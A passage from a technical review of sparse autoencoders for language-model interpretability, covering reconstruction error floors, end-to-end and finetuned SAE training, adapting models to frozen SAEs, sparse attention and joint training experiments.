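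Here R² ranged from 15 to 72%, and it was lower for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Shrinkage does not explain the result. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, but if B had only been correcting for that, its predictions would have pointed the same way as x, giving a cosine similarity of 1. The measured similarity was about 0.5.

The part of the error that B predicts is the linear error, and the remainder is the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues measure the remainder as a fraction of the activation's variance:

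nonlinear error = 1 − R²(x, x̂ + Bx)

The five-latent dictionary from the first section can produce both linear and nonlinear error. If it lacked latent 3, its error on activations made from latents 1 to 3 would always be the activation's component along latent 3's direction. A fixed matrix that projects onto that direction would predict this error perfectly, so the error would be linear. If the dictionary contains latent 3 but TopK drops it whenever two other latents score higher, the error equals that component on some tokens and zero on others. No fixed matrix can reproduce this switching, so part of the error is nonlinear.

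In the middle layers (layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter model and layer 20 of the 9-billion one), the nonlinear error was roughly the same at all SAE widths when L0 was fixed, and it fell when L0 rose. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, the error declined somewhat as width increased, but they had too few SAEs there to be sure.

For layer 20 and an L0 of about 60, the fitted total unexplained variance is 0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317), where n is the number of latents. This gives 0.31 for 16,000 latents and 0.22 for a million. In the SAE with 16,000 latents, linear and nonlinear error are about equal, at roughly 0.155 each. If the nonlinear error stays at that level as the dictionary grows, it makes up most of the 0.186 floor, and linear error accounts for only the remaining 0.03 or so.

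### What the two kinds of error consist of

Engels and colleagues explain this pattern by splitting the error into three parts:

x − x̂ = absent features + dense part + introduced error

Absent features are sparse features for which the SAE has no latent. The dense part is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise. Introduced error arises when the directions or values of the SAE's own features are slightly wrong. On this account, linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense part, while nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

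They checked this on artificial data with known answers. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations and passed them through the SAE again. They removed latents to simulate absent features, and added noise before the SAE to simulate the dense part or after it to simulate the introduced error. Their estimate of the dense part correlated at 0.98 with the noise added before the SAE, and their estimate of the introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added after it. But the method failed on sums of random vectors, where the estimated nonlinear error changed with the number of missing features even without added noise. The method's accuracy therefore depends on activations resembling SAE reconstructions, and whether they do is part of what is in question.

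If the account is right, dense structure of the kind Gao and colleagues suspected explains only a small part of the floor at layer 20, and the SAE causes most of it. Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of error further by training a new SAE on each. The SAE left 54% of the variance unexplained for linear error and 59% for nonlinear error. Latents from linear error also scored about five percentage points higher on automated explanations. Both differences favour the account but are small. Because the new SAE missed more than half of the linear error, it is also weak evidence that this error consists mainly of sparse features that lack a latent.

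The nonlinear error reduces the model's accuracy. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered part of its lost accuracy, roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. Linear error may have had a slightly larger effect for its size.

They then tried to reduce the nonlinear error without changing the model, first by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit. This search builds a code one latent at a time, choosing the latent that best matches what is still unexplained and then adjusting the values of all the latents chosen so far. It used the same dictionary and, on each token, the same number of latents as the original encoder. Unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. A poor one-pass encoder (the amortisation gap) therefore seems to explain little of the floor on these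 SAEs, although a greedy search can also miss the best code.

In their second attempt, Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of activations earlier in the model. They used separate SAEs for an earlier residual stream and for the attention and MLP outputs added to it, and tested each reconstruction as a predictor. The reconstructions predicted 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10% of the total error. This helped more than the better search and shows that latents elsewhere in the model carry some of the missing information, but it does not yield a better sparse code for layer 20.

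Gradient pursuit chose latents better but did not remove the nonlinear error, so if the SAE introduces that error, the fault must lie mainly in the dictionary's directions. Some features may not be straight directions, in which case any sum of directions will only approximate them. The limit on active latents could also cause the error. If a token has 80 features and the code allows 60, the SAE must leave out 20 even if its dictionary is perfect, and the omitted features will vary from token to token. This would explain why nonlinear error falls as L0 rises, why it barely depends on width, and why a search with the same number of latents cannot remove it. These measurements do not show whether the cause is wrong directions, which would be fitting error, or too many features for the code, which would be representation mismatch.

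### Whether SAE errors do unusual harm

An SAE's errors might also harm the model more than random errors of the same size. In March 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions and compared the effect with that of adding a random vector of the same length as the SAE's error. On the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vector did, as measured by KL divergence. He called the SAE's errors pathological. If he was right, lowering the reconstruction error further might do little to reduce the loss gap.

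The comparison depends on how the random vectors are drawn. Gurnee drew his evenly from all directions, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. If the activations of a 768-dimensional layer vary mostly within 77 dimensions, a vector drawn evenly has only about a tenth of its squared length in those dimensions, and the rest may hardly affect later layers. An SAE's error is the difference between an activation and its approximate reconstruction, so it probably lies mostly in the directions in which activations vary most.

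Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used a fairer kind of random vector, though they did not test SAE errors with it. They generated random activations r with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved each real activation x towards one of them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this method. Moving along r − x subtracts part of x as well as adding part of r, and the subtraction has a large effect of its own. They instead moved x along r₁ − r₂, the difference between two random activations. In a variant, r₁ and r₂ were both real activations other than x.

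Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison on about two million tokens and confirmed that SAE reconstructions change predictions much more than evenly drawn vectors do. The difference mostly disappeared against the new baselines. At layer 6, the SAE's errors and the random ones had nearly the same effect whatever the SAE's L0, but the match varied a lot between layers. These results are averages over many tokens, and the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

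So the errors seem about as harmful as other errors of the same size in directions the model uses. This agrees with the proportional recovery Engels and colleagues saw on Gemma 2. It also means that lowering the reconstruction error in those directions should lower the loss gap.

SAE reconstructions may also have problems other than their error. Real activations in GPT-2 sit on plateaus, where small changes barely affect the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations assembled from SAE latents lack these plateaus, even when the latents have realistic statistics and geometry. The model may therefore respond partly to how features combine, which a list of active latents does not describe.

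### Narrower text and newer models

The floor also depends on the text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 of the same two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At every L0, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs, which were trained on much broader text, and they also recovered more of the model's loss.

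The medical SAEs had less error than Gemma Scope, and a larger share of it was nonlinear, meaning that a linear map could not predict it. This fits Engels and colleagues' account. An SAE that has to cover only medicine can use latents for rarer medical features, so fewer features are absent, but the nonlinear error remains. The language model was the same in both cases, so Gemma Scope's extra linear error cannot be a property of the model's activations on medical text. The medical SAEs improve on medical text by giving up coverage of other text, and the experiment gives no evidence that one SAE of the same size could do as well on all text.

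Wider SAEs can also perform worse than narrower ones in more recent work. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On attention outputs in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the wider SAEs preserved the model's performance less reliably than the narrower ones at the same L0. At one early attention layer, they also explained an unusually small share of the variance. He and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary splits stable features into fragments. But a wide SAE could copy a narrow one and leave its other latents unused, so the best wide SAE cannot reconstruct worse than the best narrow one. When a wider SAE does reconstruct worse, at least the difference between their errors is fitting error.

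He and colleagues also found that doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed the average variance explained across layers but generally reduced the loss gap. SAEs on attention outputs preserved performance worst, whereas in Google's Gemma 3 models the residual stream had the larger gap. Recovery also varied with depth, so no single number would describe the floor even for this one model. Recovery was high in the first two layers, dropped sharply in layers 2 to 4 and then gradually improved.

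A research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), describes a related problem in comparing models of different sizes. At fixed sparsity, explained variance rose with model size because the activations varied more, but the SAEs preserved the larger models' behaviour less well. The log's sole author does not claim to have found a hard limit, but the result is another reason not to compare floors across models by explained variance alone.

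### The same floor in a different model

If an error remained after the dictionary, the encoder and their training had been improved as far as possible, it would be the limit for only one set of model weights. Gao and colleagues' results show that the limit for a given dictionary depends on the model. Within a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error at k = 32, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew. But nothing in these models' training encouraged sparse activations, so the differences between them do not show what would happen if training did.

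In GPT-2 small, for example, the two most frequently active latents in every SAE that Gao and colleagues inspected responded to how early or late a token came in the context. They were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. An SAE fitted to the finished model has to reconstruct this dense component whether the model's computation constantly requires position or the model represents it only because training did not penalize doing so.

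Engels and colleagues added the error back and showed that later layers use what the SAE missed, but not that they had to use it. Testing this requires changing the weights, either slightly, with low-rank adapters like those Chen and colleagues used, or by retraining the whole model.

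## Experiments that retrain one side: the autoencoder or the finished model

Researchers can improve the match between a finished model and its SAE by keeping the model fixed and training the SAE on the model's predictions, or by keeping the SAE fixed and adjusting the model. Changing only one of them shows how much of the gap that change can remove, and it takes far less compute than training a model from scratch.

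### Training the SAE on the model's predictions

An ordinary SAE learns to copy activations without any information about which parts of them affect the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, supplied that information. During training they passed the SAE's output through the rest of the model and compared the resulting prediction with the original one. They tested three training losses:

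local: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

end-to-end: KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁

end-to-end with downstream reconstruction: KL(ŷ, y) + λ‖z‖₁ + β/(L − l) · Σⱼ ‖x̂ⱼ − xⱼ‖²

Here y is the model's predicted distribution over next tokens, ŷ is its prediction with the SAE in place, and L is the number of layers in the model. The sum in the third loss compares activations with and without the SAE at each layer j after the SAE's layer l. In the two end-to-end versions, the gradient passes back through the later layers to the SAE, but the model's weights never change.

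In the worked example from the first section, the code with the lowest squared error drops latent 3, the only one that the later layers use. An end-to-end SAE would do better to keep only latent 3. With that single active latent, the prediction would match the original, apart from any shrinkage, even though the reconstruction would miss 99% of the activation's squared length.

Braun and colleagues trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on about 410 million tokens, at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. For L0 between 50 and 300, both end-to-end versions had less than 45% of the local SAE's loss gap at the same L0. They also picked out three SAEs with similar loss gaps:

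| Training loss | L0 | Latents in use | Loss gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The model and L0 were the same for both SAEs, so more than half of the local SAE's loss gap was fitting error. This error came from the local SAE's training objective rather than a shortage of training. Braun and colleagues tried giving the local SAE twice as much text or a dictionary two-thirds larger, and neither noticeably improved its trade-off between L0 and loss. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

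With the pure end-to-end SAE, which achieved a low loss, activations at every later layer were much further from the original ones than with the local SAE, so the model may have reached similar predictions through different computations. The third loss discourages this. When it was added, activations in the last layers were about as close to the original ones as with the local SAE, and the improvement in loss remained. Most of the gain therefore does not seem to depend on the model using different computations.

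Another reason to distrust pure end-to-end SAEs is that they did not reliably find the same directions when training started from a different random seed, according to Apollo Research's *Identifying functionally important features with end-to-end sparse dictionary learning*, a summary of the same work. Local SAEs and those with downstream reconstruction reliably found the same directions. If many different dictionaries give nearly the same predictions, a small loss gap is weak evidence that any one of them contains the model's own features.

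### A short finetune instead of full end-to-end training

Most of this benefit does not require end-to-end training from the start. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens and then used a combined loss for the last 25 million:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

The program recomputes α for every batch so both terms have the same size and the total stays on the scale of the original squared error. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, α is 200 and the loss is 2. Settings such as the learning rate and the sparsity penalty can therefore carry over from the first phase. The program has to treat α as a constant when it computes the gradient, because otherwise the KL divergence would cancel out and have no effect on the SAE's training.

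This finetune cut the loss gap by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and 40, 80 or 160 of them active, it matched or beat end-to-end training on all 500 million tokens, in about half the time. With only 20 active latents, it did worse and had not converged. Those SAEs may need more than 25 million tokens, or a different learning rate.

The savings can be much larger when researchers train several SAEs on one model. For six SAEs at a middle layer, Karvonen estimates that full end-to-end training could require up to 48 times as much computation in the language model. A factor of four comes from the extra passes through the model, and a factor of two from running the later layers. The remaining factor of six comes from the SAEs no longer being able to share one set of recorded activations.

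Tuning on KL divergence alone, without the squared error, gave almost the same loss but a much worse reconstruction. The combined loss therefore improves predictions without giving up reconstruction of the activation. Braun and colleagues' third loss does the same by a different method.

Karvonen tested SAEs on SAEBench, which measures how well latents isolate particular concepts. SAEs trained end-to-end throughout scored notably lower on several tests than those trained mostly on squared error, even though their loss gaps were nearly equal. Karvonen suspects that the order of the training text contributed, because end-to-end training must process whole passages and cannot shuffle activations from many texts. The short finetune improved some scores substantially and lowered others on ReLU SAEs. On TopK SAEs, the changes were smaller and less consistent.

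### "Joint" training with a frozen model

Some papers call their method joint training even though the language model stays fixed. They train two parts of the decomposition together, so their results are about fitting error and cannot show whether a different model would be easier to decompose.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, added two components to an SAE: an extra linear map from the code to the reconstruction, and a component that multiplies latents together to capture how features combine. Training the SAE and both components together on activations from OpenLLaMA-3B lowered the reconstruction error from 0.275 to 0.162 and the KL divergence by about 52%. Adding the components to an already trained SAE helped less, lowering reconstruction error by about 23% and KL divergence by about 30%.

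Claflin takes this as evidence that models store combinations of features in a form that SAEs miss, but most of the gain came from the linear map. The map alone lowered the KL divergence by 51%, compared with 9% for the products. If the map W takes the same code z as input as the decoder D, their outputs sum to Dz + Wz = (D + W)z, which a single decoder could produce. The linear part of the gain would then come from easier optimisation, not from anything a sparse code cannot express. The baseline may also have been weak, since Claflin reports an error of 0.136 for another SAE with 50,000 latents that was trained on its own. If that figure is on the same scale, it is lower than the error from joint training.

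Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used joint training for a different purpose, which was to make each latent stand for one concept. A second, smaller SAE learns to rebuild the first SAE's decoder directions from a shared set, and the first SAE pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild:

penalty for latent i = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Here dᵢ is the latent's direction, d̂ᵢ is the second SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. On GPT-2 large, the average correlation between latents' activity fell by 7.5%, and scores on an automated test of the latents' descriptions rose by 7.6%. For example, one latent for the word "too" split into one for "excessively" and one for "also".

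But the gap grew. Squared error rose by 9.3%, and the SAE raised the model's loss by 3.1% instead of 2.5%, or roughly 0.11 nats instead of 0.09. A control with both SAEs but no penalty showed no such changes, so the larger gap comes from the penalty rather than from training two SAEs together.

### Adapting the model to a frozen SAE

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach and adjusted the language model around a finished SAE. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which add a small trainable correction to each frozen weight matrix W:

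Wx becomes Wx + ABx

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million numbers. With a rank r of 64, A has 64 columns and B has 64 rows, so together they contain 256,000. The correction can use at most 64 directions of its input, and its output spans at most 64 directions. Removing the adapters restores the original model.

Training adjusts the adapters to minimise KL(ŷ, y), where y is the original model's prediction and ŷ is the adapted model's prediction with the SAE inserted. End-to-end SAEs minimise the same KL term, but here the gradient changes the model rather than the SAE. Because the target is the original model's prediction rather than the actual next token, this loss does not directly train the adapters to improve the model's general knowledge of the training text.

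Training the adapters on 15 million tokens cut the loss gap by 30 to 55% for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The reduction was largest for SAEs with a low L0 or a narrow dictionary, and for larger models. Chen and colleagues suggest that these SAEs had a larger gap to start with. Higher-rank adapters gave a lower loss, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped, so further training could reduce the gap by more than 55%. Chen and colleagues estimate that the procedure is about ten million times faster than training a model from scratch with its SAE.

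Much of the loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, remained after adaptation. Gemma-2-2B scored 49.3% without the SAE and 44.2% with it, and adaptation raised the score with the SAE to 45.8%. The adapted model scored 50.0% once the SAE was removed, so adaptation had not harmed its general ability. The 9-billion-parameter model's score without the SAE fell slightly after adaptation, from 70.0% to 68.8%.

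### Why the loss can fall when the reconstruction stays the same

The Gemma Scope runs separate the loss gap from the reconstruction error unusually well. These SAEs use JumpReLU, so the number of active latents (L0) depends on how many exceed their thresholds, and it could change if the layers before the SAE changed. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The SAE's inputs, codes and reconstructions therefore stayed the same, and so did its reconstruction error.

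The loss gap nevertheless fell by 30 to 55%. At least that much of the gap came from how later layers responded to the altered input, rather than from information the SAE had lost. Later layers receive all their input through the residual stream, so whatever the adapted layers used to improve their predictions must already have been in the reconstructions of the current and earlier tokens.

The correction also seems to be simple. On Gemma-2-2B, adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all later layers. Activations after the SAE moved slightly closer to those of the original model, so the adapters appear to undo some of the SAE's distortion rather than teach the model a different computation. Loss increased on 37% of tokens, and most of the average improvement came from small gains on many tokens.

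If later layers work poorly with an SAE's output, one can finetune the SAE instead of the model. Karvonen compared the two approaches on a TopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, using 25 million tokens for each. Finetuning the SAE did slightly better than training rank-16 adapters throughout the model, and much better than training adapters only after the SAE.

Karvonen also left both the SAE and the model unchanged and put a small linear correction between them, so that x̂ became x̂ + UVx̂. This gave about 60% of the finetune's benefit, and a small nonlinear network in the same place did about as well. The linear version is equivalent to an SAE with a different decoder:

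x̂ + UVx̂ = (I + UV)Dz + (I + UV)b

It therefore corrects fitting error, even though the SAE's weights stay the same. In another test, a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights produced more than half of the finetune's benefit.

These gains largely overlapped, since adding the linear correction or nonlinear network to an already finetuned SAE brought little further improvement. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share an error that several methods can easily correct. The adapters probably remove much of this same error, so the later layers' sensitivity to altered input and the SAE's fitting error are largely the same mismatch.

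This makes small gaps in jointly trained models harder to interpret, because their later layers can adapt to the SAE's output in the same way even if the activations don't become sparser. Chen and colleagues used the same SAE throughout, so their results do not show whether the adapted layers tolerate SAE errors in general or only the errors of that SAE.

Karvonen's comparison gives a hint that changing the activations may also help. Adapters throughout the model did much better than adapters only after the SAE, and the main difference is that the earlier layers could produce activations that suited the SAE. However, tuning the SAE for the original activations worked slightly better than both, so the experiment gives no evidence that the original activations were the obstacle.

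### Speed and final loss

Chen and colleagues reached a given loss much sooner by adapting the model than by end-to-end training. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on two models, then added rank-64 adapters to every layer. The times below are how long each method took to reach a given loss with the SAE inserted.

| Model | Loss (nats) | SAE plus adapters | End-to-end SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
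| Gemma-2-2B | 2.60 | 12 hours | 37 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.57 | 12 hours | 243 hours |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.55 | 107 hours | not reached |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.73 | 9 hours | 96 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.70 | 70 hours | 156 hours |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.67 | not reached | 213 hours |

On Llama-3.2-1B, the end-to-end SAE's final loss was about 0.03 nats lower. This could be because adapters have to work with the latents learned by minimizing squared error, while an end-to-end SAE can replace a latent that the predictions hardly use with one that matters more. However, the end-to-end SAEs may not have fully converged even after more than a week of training, and Chen and colleagues did not tune their learning rate. Karvonen's finetune also weakens the speed argument for adapters, because it achieves a similar improvement with little compute and without changing the language model.

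### Several SAEs at once

When a model contains SAEs at several layers, their errors interact. The first SAE changes the input to the next one, which was trained on unaltered activations and may reconstruct the altered ones poorly. Chen and colleagues therefore inserted all the SAEs during adaptation, so that the adapters could learn to adjust to their combined effect. They used the same TopK SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B as in the first section, with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50.

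| SAEs inserted | Loss before adaptation | Loss after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (layers 10, 20 and 30) | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 (every fourth layer from 4 to 28) | 7.83 | 2.78 |

After 15 million tokens, the adapted model with three SAEs had a lower loss than the unadapted model with one. With seven SAEs, the model was almost useless before adaptation. Adaptation lowered its loss by five nats, to only 0.33 nats above that of the adapted model with three SAEs.

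The source of the improvement is less clear in these TopK runs than in the JumpReLU runs. TopK fixes the number of active latents for every input, so Chen and colleagues were able to adapt every layer, including those before and between the SAEs. The model could therefore have learned to tolerate the SAEs' errors, to stop them from building up, or to produce activations that the SAEs encode more accurately.

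Changing only the SAEs can also reduce the combined damage. In *RESAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) use the fact that much of the residual stream at one layer is predictable from an earlier layer. They fit a linear map, plus an offset, from each selected layer to the next selected layer, and train the later SAE only on the part of the later activation that the map does not predict. To reconstruct the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

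They tested this on four layers of Pythia-1.4B, whose loss without SAEs was 2.260. The new SAEs explained less of the activations' variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level (78 to 86%, against 82 to 90%). When each SAE received activations that earlier SAEs had not altered, the new ones still gave a lower loss than ordinary ones at every level, reaching 2.398 with 320 active latents per layer. In the more realistic test, where earlier SAEs had already altered each SAE's input, ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest active latents, and the new ones did better with 160 or 320.

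The comparison favours the new SAEs somewhat, because each later reconstruction also draws on the codes from earlier layers. With k active latents per layer, the fourth reconstruction can depend on 4k latents, while an ordinary SAE there uses only k, though both methods use the same total number of active latents across the four layers. The language model stayed frozen, so at least some of the damage from combining SAEs comes from their training.

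### Making attention sparse at a nearly fixed loss

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) tried to make a finished model sparser while keeping its loss almost constant. Their experiment tests whether the model itself could work more sparsely, which adapting a model to an SAE does not test. They worked on attention, the part of a transformer that carries information between token positions, and did not use an SAE to constrain the model.

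An attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) gives each earlier position a weight, and the current position receives a weighted average of what those positions contain. Each pair of positions is an edge. Ordinary attention weights can be tiny but never exactly zero, so every edge contributes to the average. Draye and colleagues added a gate to each edge, which removes the edge completely when closed. The gate is open with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where the vector qᵢ comes from the receiving position, kⱼ comes from the sending one, and σ turns their dot product into a number between 0 and 1.

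Training minimises the expected number of open gates, on condition that the model's cross-entropy loss (CE) stays at or below a target τ. The objective combines the two:

expected number of open gates + λ (CE − τ)

The weight λ rises while the loss is above the target and falls while it is below. The model therefore closes more gates only while its predictions remain good enough, and researchers don't have to choose the strength of the sparsity penalty in advance.

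| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Edges still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. On the 64-token passages used for GPT-2, 0.22% of edges is fewer than ten per head, so most positions receive nothing through a given head. OLMo-7B also kept most of its performance on a range of standard benchmarks.

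The loss rose slightly, by about 0.02 and 0.04 nats, even though the sparse models had extra training. GPT-2 was trained on at least 20 billion more tokens, during which an ordinary model might have improved. To make a fairer comparison, Draye and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, training a sparse and an ordinary version on the same 5 billion tokens. The two reached comparable losses, although the sparse one kept only about 0.4% of its edges. Their scores on two tests of finding information in long texts differed by no more than 0.3 percentage points. Draye and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

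Some of the edges were probably easy to remove. Ordinary attention weights have to add up to one, so a head must put weight somewhere even when no earlier position is useful. In the original GPT-2, later layers put much of this weight on the first token of the passage, but in the sparse version this almost disappeared from layer 5 onward. Removing such edges makes the model sparser without requiring it to compute anything differently.

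Retraining also changed, to some extent, which components the model used. When Draye and colleagues ranked attention heads by their importance to two tasks, only 40 to 50% of the top heads were the same in the original and sparse versions. In the sparse version, reproducing 90% of the model's preference for the right answer took 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer edges between components, depending on the task. On one copying task, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed nine.

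So the density of a finished model's attention is a poor guide to how dense it needs to be. The same may not hold for activations, because a model with few attention edges can still send dense vectors along them, and the MLP sublayers and residual stream remained unrestricted. Draye and colleagues trained new sparse decompositions of the MLP outputs in both versions of GPT-2, using cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict MLP outputs from sparse codes of the MLP inputs in the same and earlier layers. Both sets of transcoders passed the same 80% threshold on a measure of how well they stand in for the original computation, which leaves open whether sparser attention made the MLP outputs easier to decompose.

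## Experiments that train the model and its autoencoders together

The most literal form of joint training trains the model and its SAE from the start on one loss, which adds the SAE's loss to the model's own:

total loss = CE + λR

CE is the model's next-token cross-entropy, R is the SAE's loss (the squared error plus any sparsity penalty), and λ sets the balance between them. In this form, the later layers receive the original activation rather than the reconstruction, so the SAE can influence the model only through the gradient of R.

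### Where the gradient goes

Each training step has four parts:

1. The model processes a batch of text, and the SAE encodes and reconstructs the activation x at its site.
2. The gradient of R updates the SAE's encoder and decoder. CE does not depend on their weights, so it has no effect on them.
3. The gradient of R also passes through x into the layers before the site, where it adds to the gradient of CE.
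4. The layers after the site receive only the gradient of CE, because R does not depend on them.

The third part makes the training joint. If the program blocks the gradient at x, as in cell A of the two-by-two design, the SAE is in effect fitted post hoc to a model that is still changing. This may be worse than ordinary post-hoc fitting, since the SAE spends much of its training on activations that the finished model no longer produces.

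If the gradient does reach the model, it changes the activations. In the simplest case, where the active latents have perpendicular directions and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the gradient of ‖x − x̂‖² with respect to x is 2(x − x̂). Gradient descent therefore moves each activation towards its reconstruction. In the first section's example, the activation was (3.4, 3.7, 2) and its reconstruction was (3, 4, 2), so moving a tenth of the way gives (3.36, 3.73, 2). The component along latent 3, which TopK discarded, falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

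The cross-entropy loss may pull the other way. In that example the later layers used only the component along latent 3, which we can call c, and computed the log-odds of the right token as 4c. If nothing else can change, the total loss depends on c as

−ln σ(4c) + λc²

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. With λ = 1, this is smallest when c is about 0.37. The model's own loss has then risen from 0.13 to 0.21 nats. The loss with the SAE inserted is still 0.69, because the reconstruction still omits latent 3. The loss gap has fallen from 0.57 to 0.49 nats, but only because the model now predicts worse.

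A real model could instead learn to carry the same information along a direction that the SAE keeps, which would close the gap without making the predictions worse. The equations allow both outcomes, and only an experiment can show which one gradient descent finds.

### The reward for shrinking

The model can also lower an unnormalised reconstruction term by shrinking its activations, which is the simplest way to reduce the error without improving the reconstruction. Multiplying every activation and the SAE's offset by α multiplies the squared error by α², so the gradient includes a push towards smaller activations unless the reconstruction is already perfect.

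In GPT-2, the cross-entropy loss does little to stop the whole residual stream from shrinking, because layer normalisation rescales each sublayer's input to a standard size and the predictions barely change. Dividing the squared error by ‖x‖² solves the problem, because scaling the residual stream by α multiplies both by α². Dividing by ‖x‖ is only a partial fix, because the normalised error still shrinks in proportion to α.

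### Lai's regularisation experiment

Peter Lai tried this kind of training on a very small model in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*. He treats the SAE loss as a regulariser, an extra term that steers a model's weights towards a desired property, and his training loss is

CE + (1/L) Σᵢ (λᵢ Rᵢ / ‖Xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

Here Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the reconstruction and sparsity losses of the i-th SAE, ‖Xᵢ‖ is the length of the activations at its site, and L is the number of layers. Lai divided by ‖Xᵢ‖ to stop the activations from shrinking. He derived the two SAE terms from Anthropic's 2023 work, which used squared error and an L1 penalty. If his terms have the same form, training still rewards shrinking to some extent, because halving the activations would halve both terms. This does not affect his results, because he measured the loss gap, which does not depend on scale.

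The model is a four-layer GPT-2 with a 64-dimensional residual stream, and it predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Lai placed SAEs before and after every transformer block, five in total, and aimed for an L0 of about 10 during training. He then discarded these SAEs and trained new ones, at a range of sparsities, on the regularised model and on a model trained without the extra terms. He repeated this for ten independently trained pairs of models and averaged the results.

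At an L0 of about 50, the new SAEs had a smaller average loss gap on the regularised models at all five sites. Across the range of sparsities, regularisation helped reliably at most sites, but at layer 3 it usually helped and occasionally produced worse SAEs than no regularisation. Lai also inserted SAEs at all five sites at once and compared the combined rise in loss with the total number of active latents. The regularised models did better on this test too, which matters because errors at several layers can compound badly, as they did in Llama-3.1-8B.

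The regularised models' own loss was slightly lower than the plain models' after the same number of training steps at the same learning rate. Lai suggests that the extra terms reduced overfitting, because the text is so short that training went through it several times.

Reduced overfitting could also explain part of the improvement in the SAEs. A model that memorises passages has to represent many details of its training text, and a small dictionary may reconstruct those details poorly. Anything that reduces memorisation, such as stopping training earlier, might then make the activations easier to decompose. Lai did not compare his method with an ordinary regulariser, so it is unclear how much of the gain is specific to the SAE loss. The overfitting explanation would not apply to a large model that sees most of its text only once.

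Lai did not tune the training settings, and he chose large values of λ to make the effect easy to see. He notes that the model's predictions start to get worse when λ is too large, but he did not determine where this begins. The experiment therefore gives one favourable point on the trade-off between the model's own loss and the gap, on a dataset where regularisation would probably help anyway.

### How sparse 50 latents are in 64 dimensions

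The comparison at an L0 of 50 is a weak test of sparsity because reconstruction is nearly trivial at that L0 when the residual stream has only 64 dimensions. If the activations were Gaussian noise with equal variance in every dimension, and the dictionary had two opposite latents for each dimension, keeping the 50 entries largest in magnitude would leave only about 0.6% of the variance unexplained. Keeping the ten largest would leave 43%.

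So at an L0 of 50, a nearly perfect code exists whether or not the activations have any sparse structure. Much of the plain model's remaining reconstruction gap at that sparsity is probably fitting error, and regularisation may have helped by making the activations easier for an SAE to fit. The results near an L0 of 10 are better evidence that the model itself became sparser.

Published SAEs for larger models activate far fewer latents relative to the model's dimension. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* describes SAEs whose L0 ranges from 5 at the first layer to 70 at the ninth, in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. An L0 of 70 is 9% of the dimension, compared with 78% in Lai's comparison. At 78%, GPT-2 small would have 600 active latents per token. Inserting the GPT-2 SAEs gave a loss of 3.3 to 3.6 nats, against 3.3 for the untouched model,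 leaving a gap of up to 0.3 nats that joint training could reduce.

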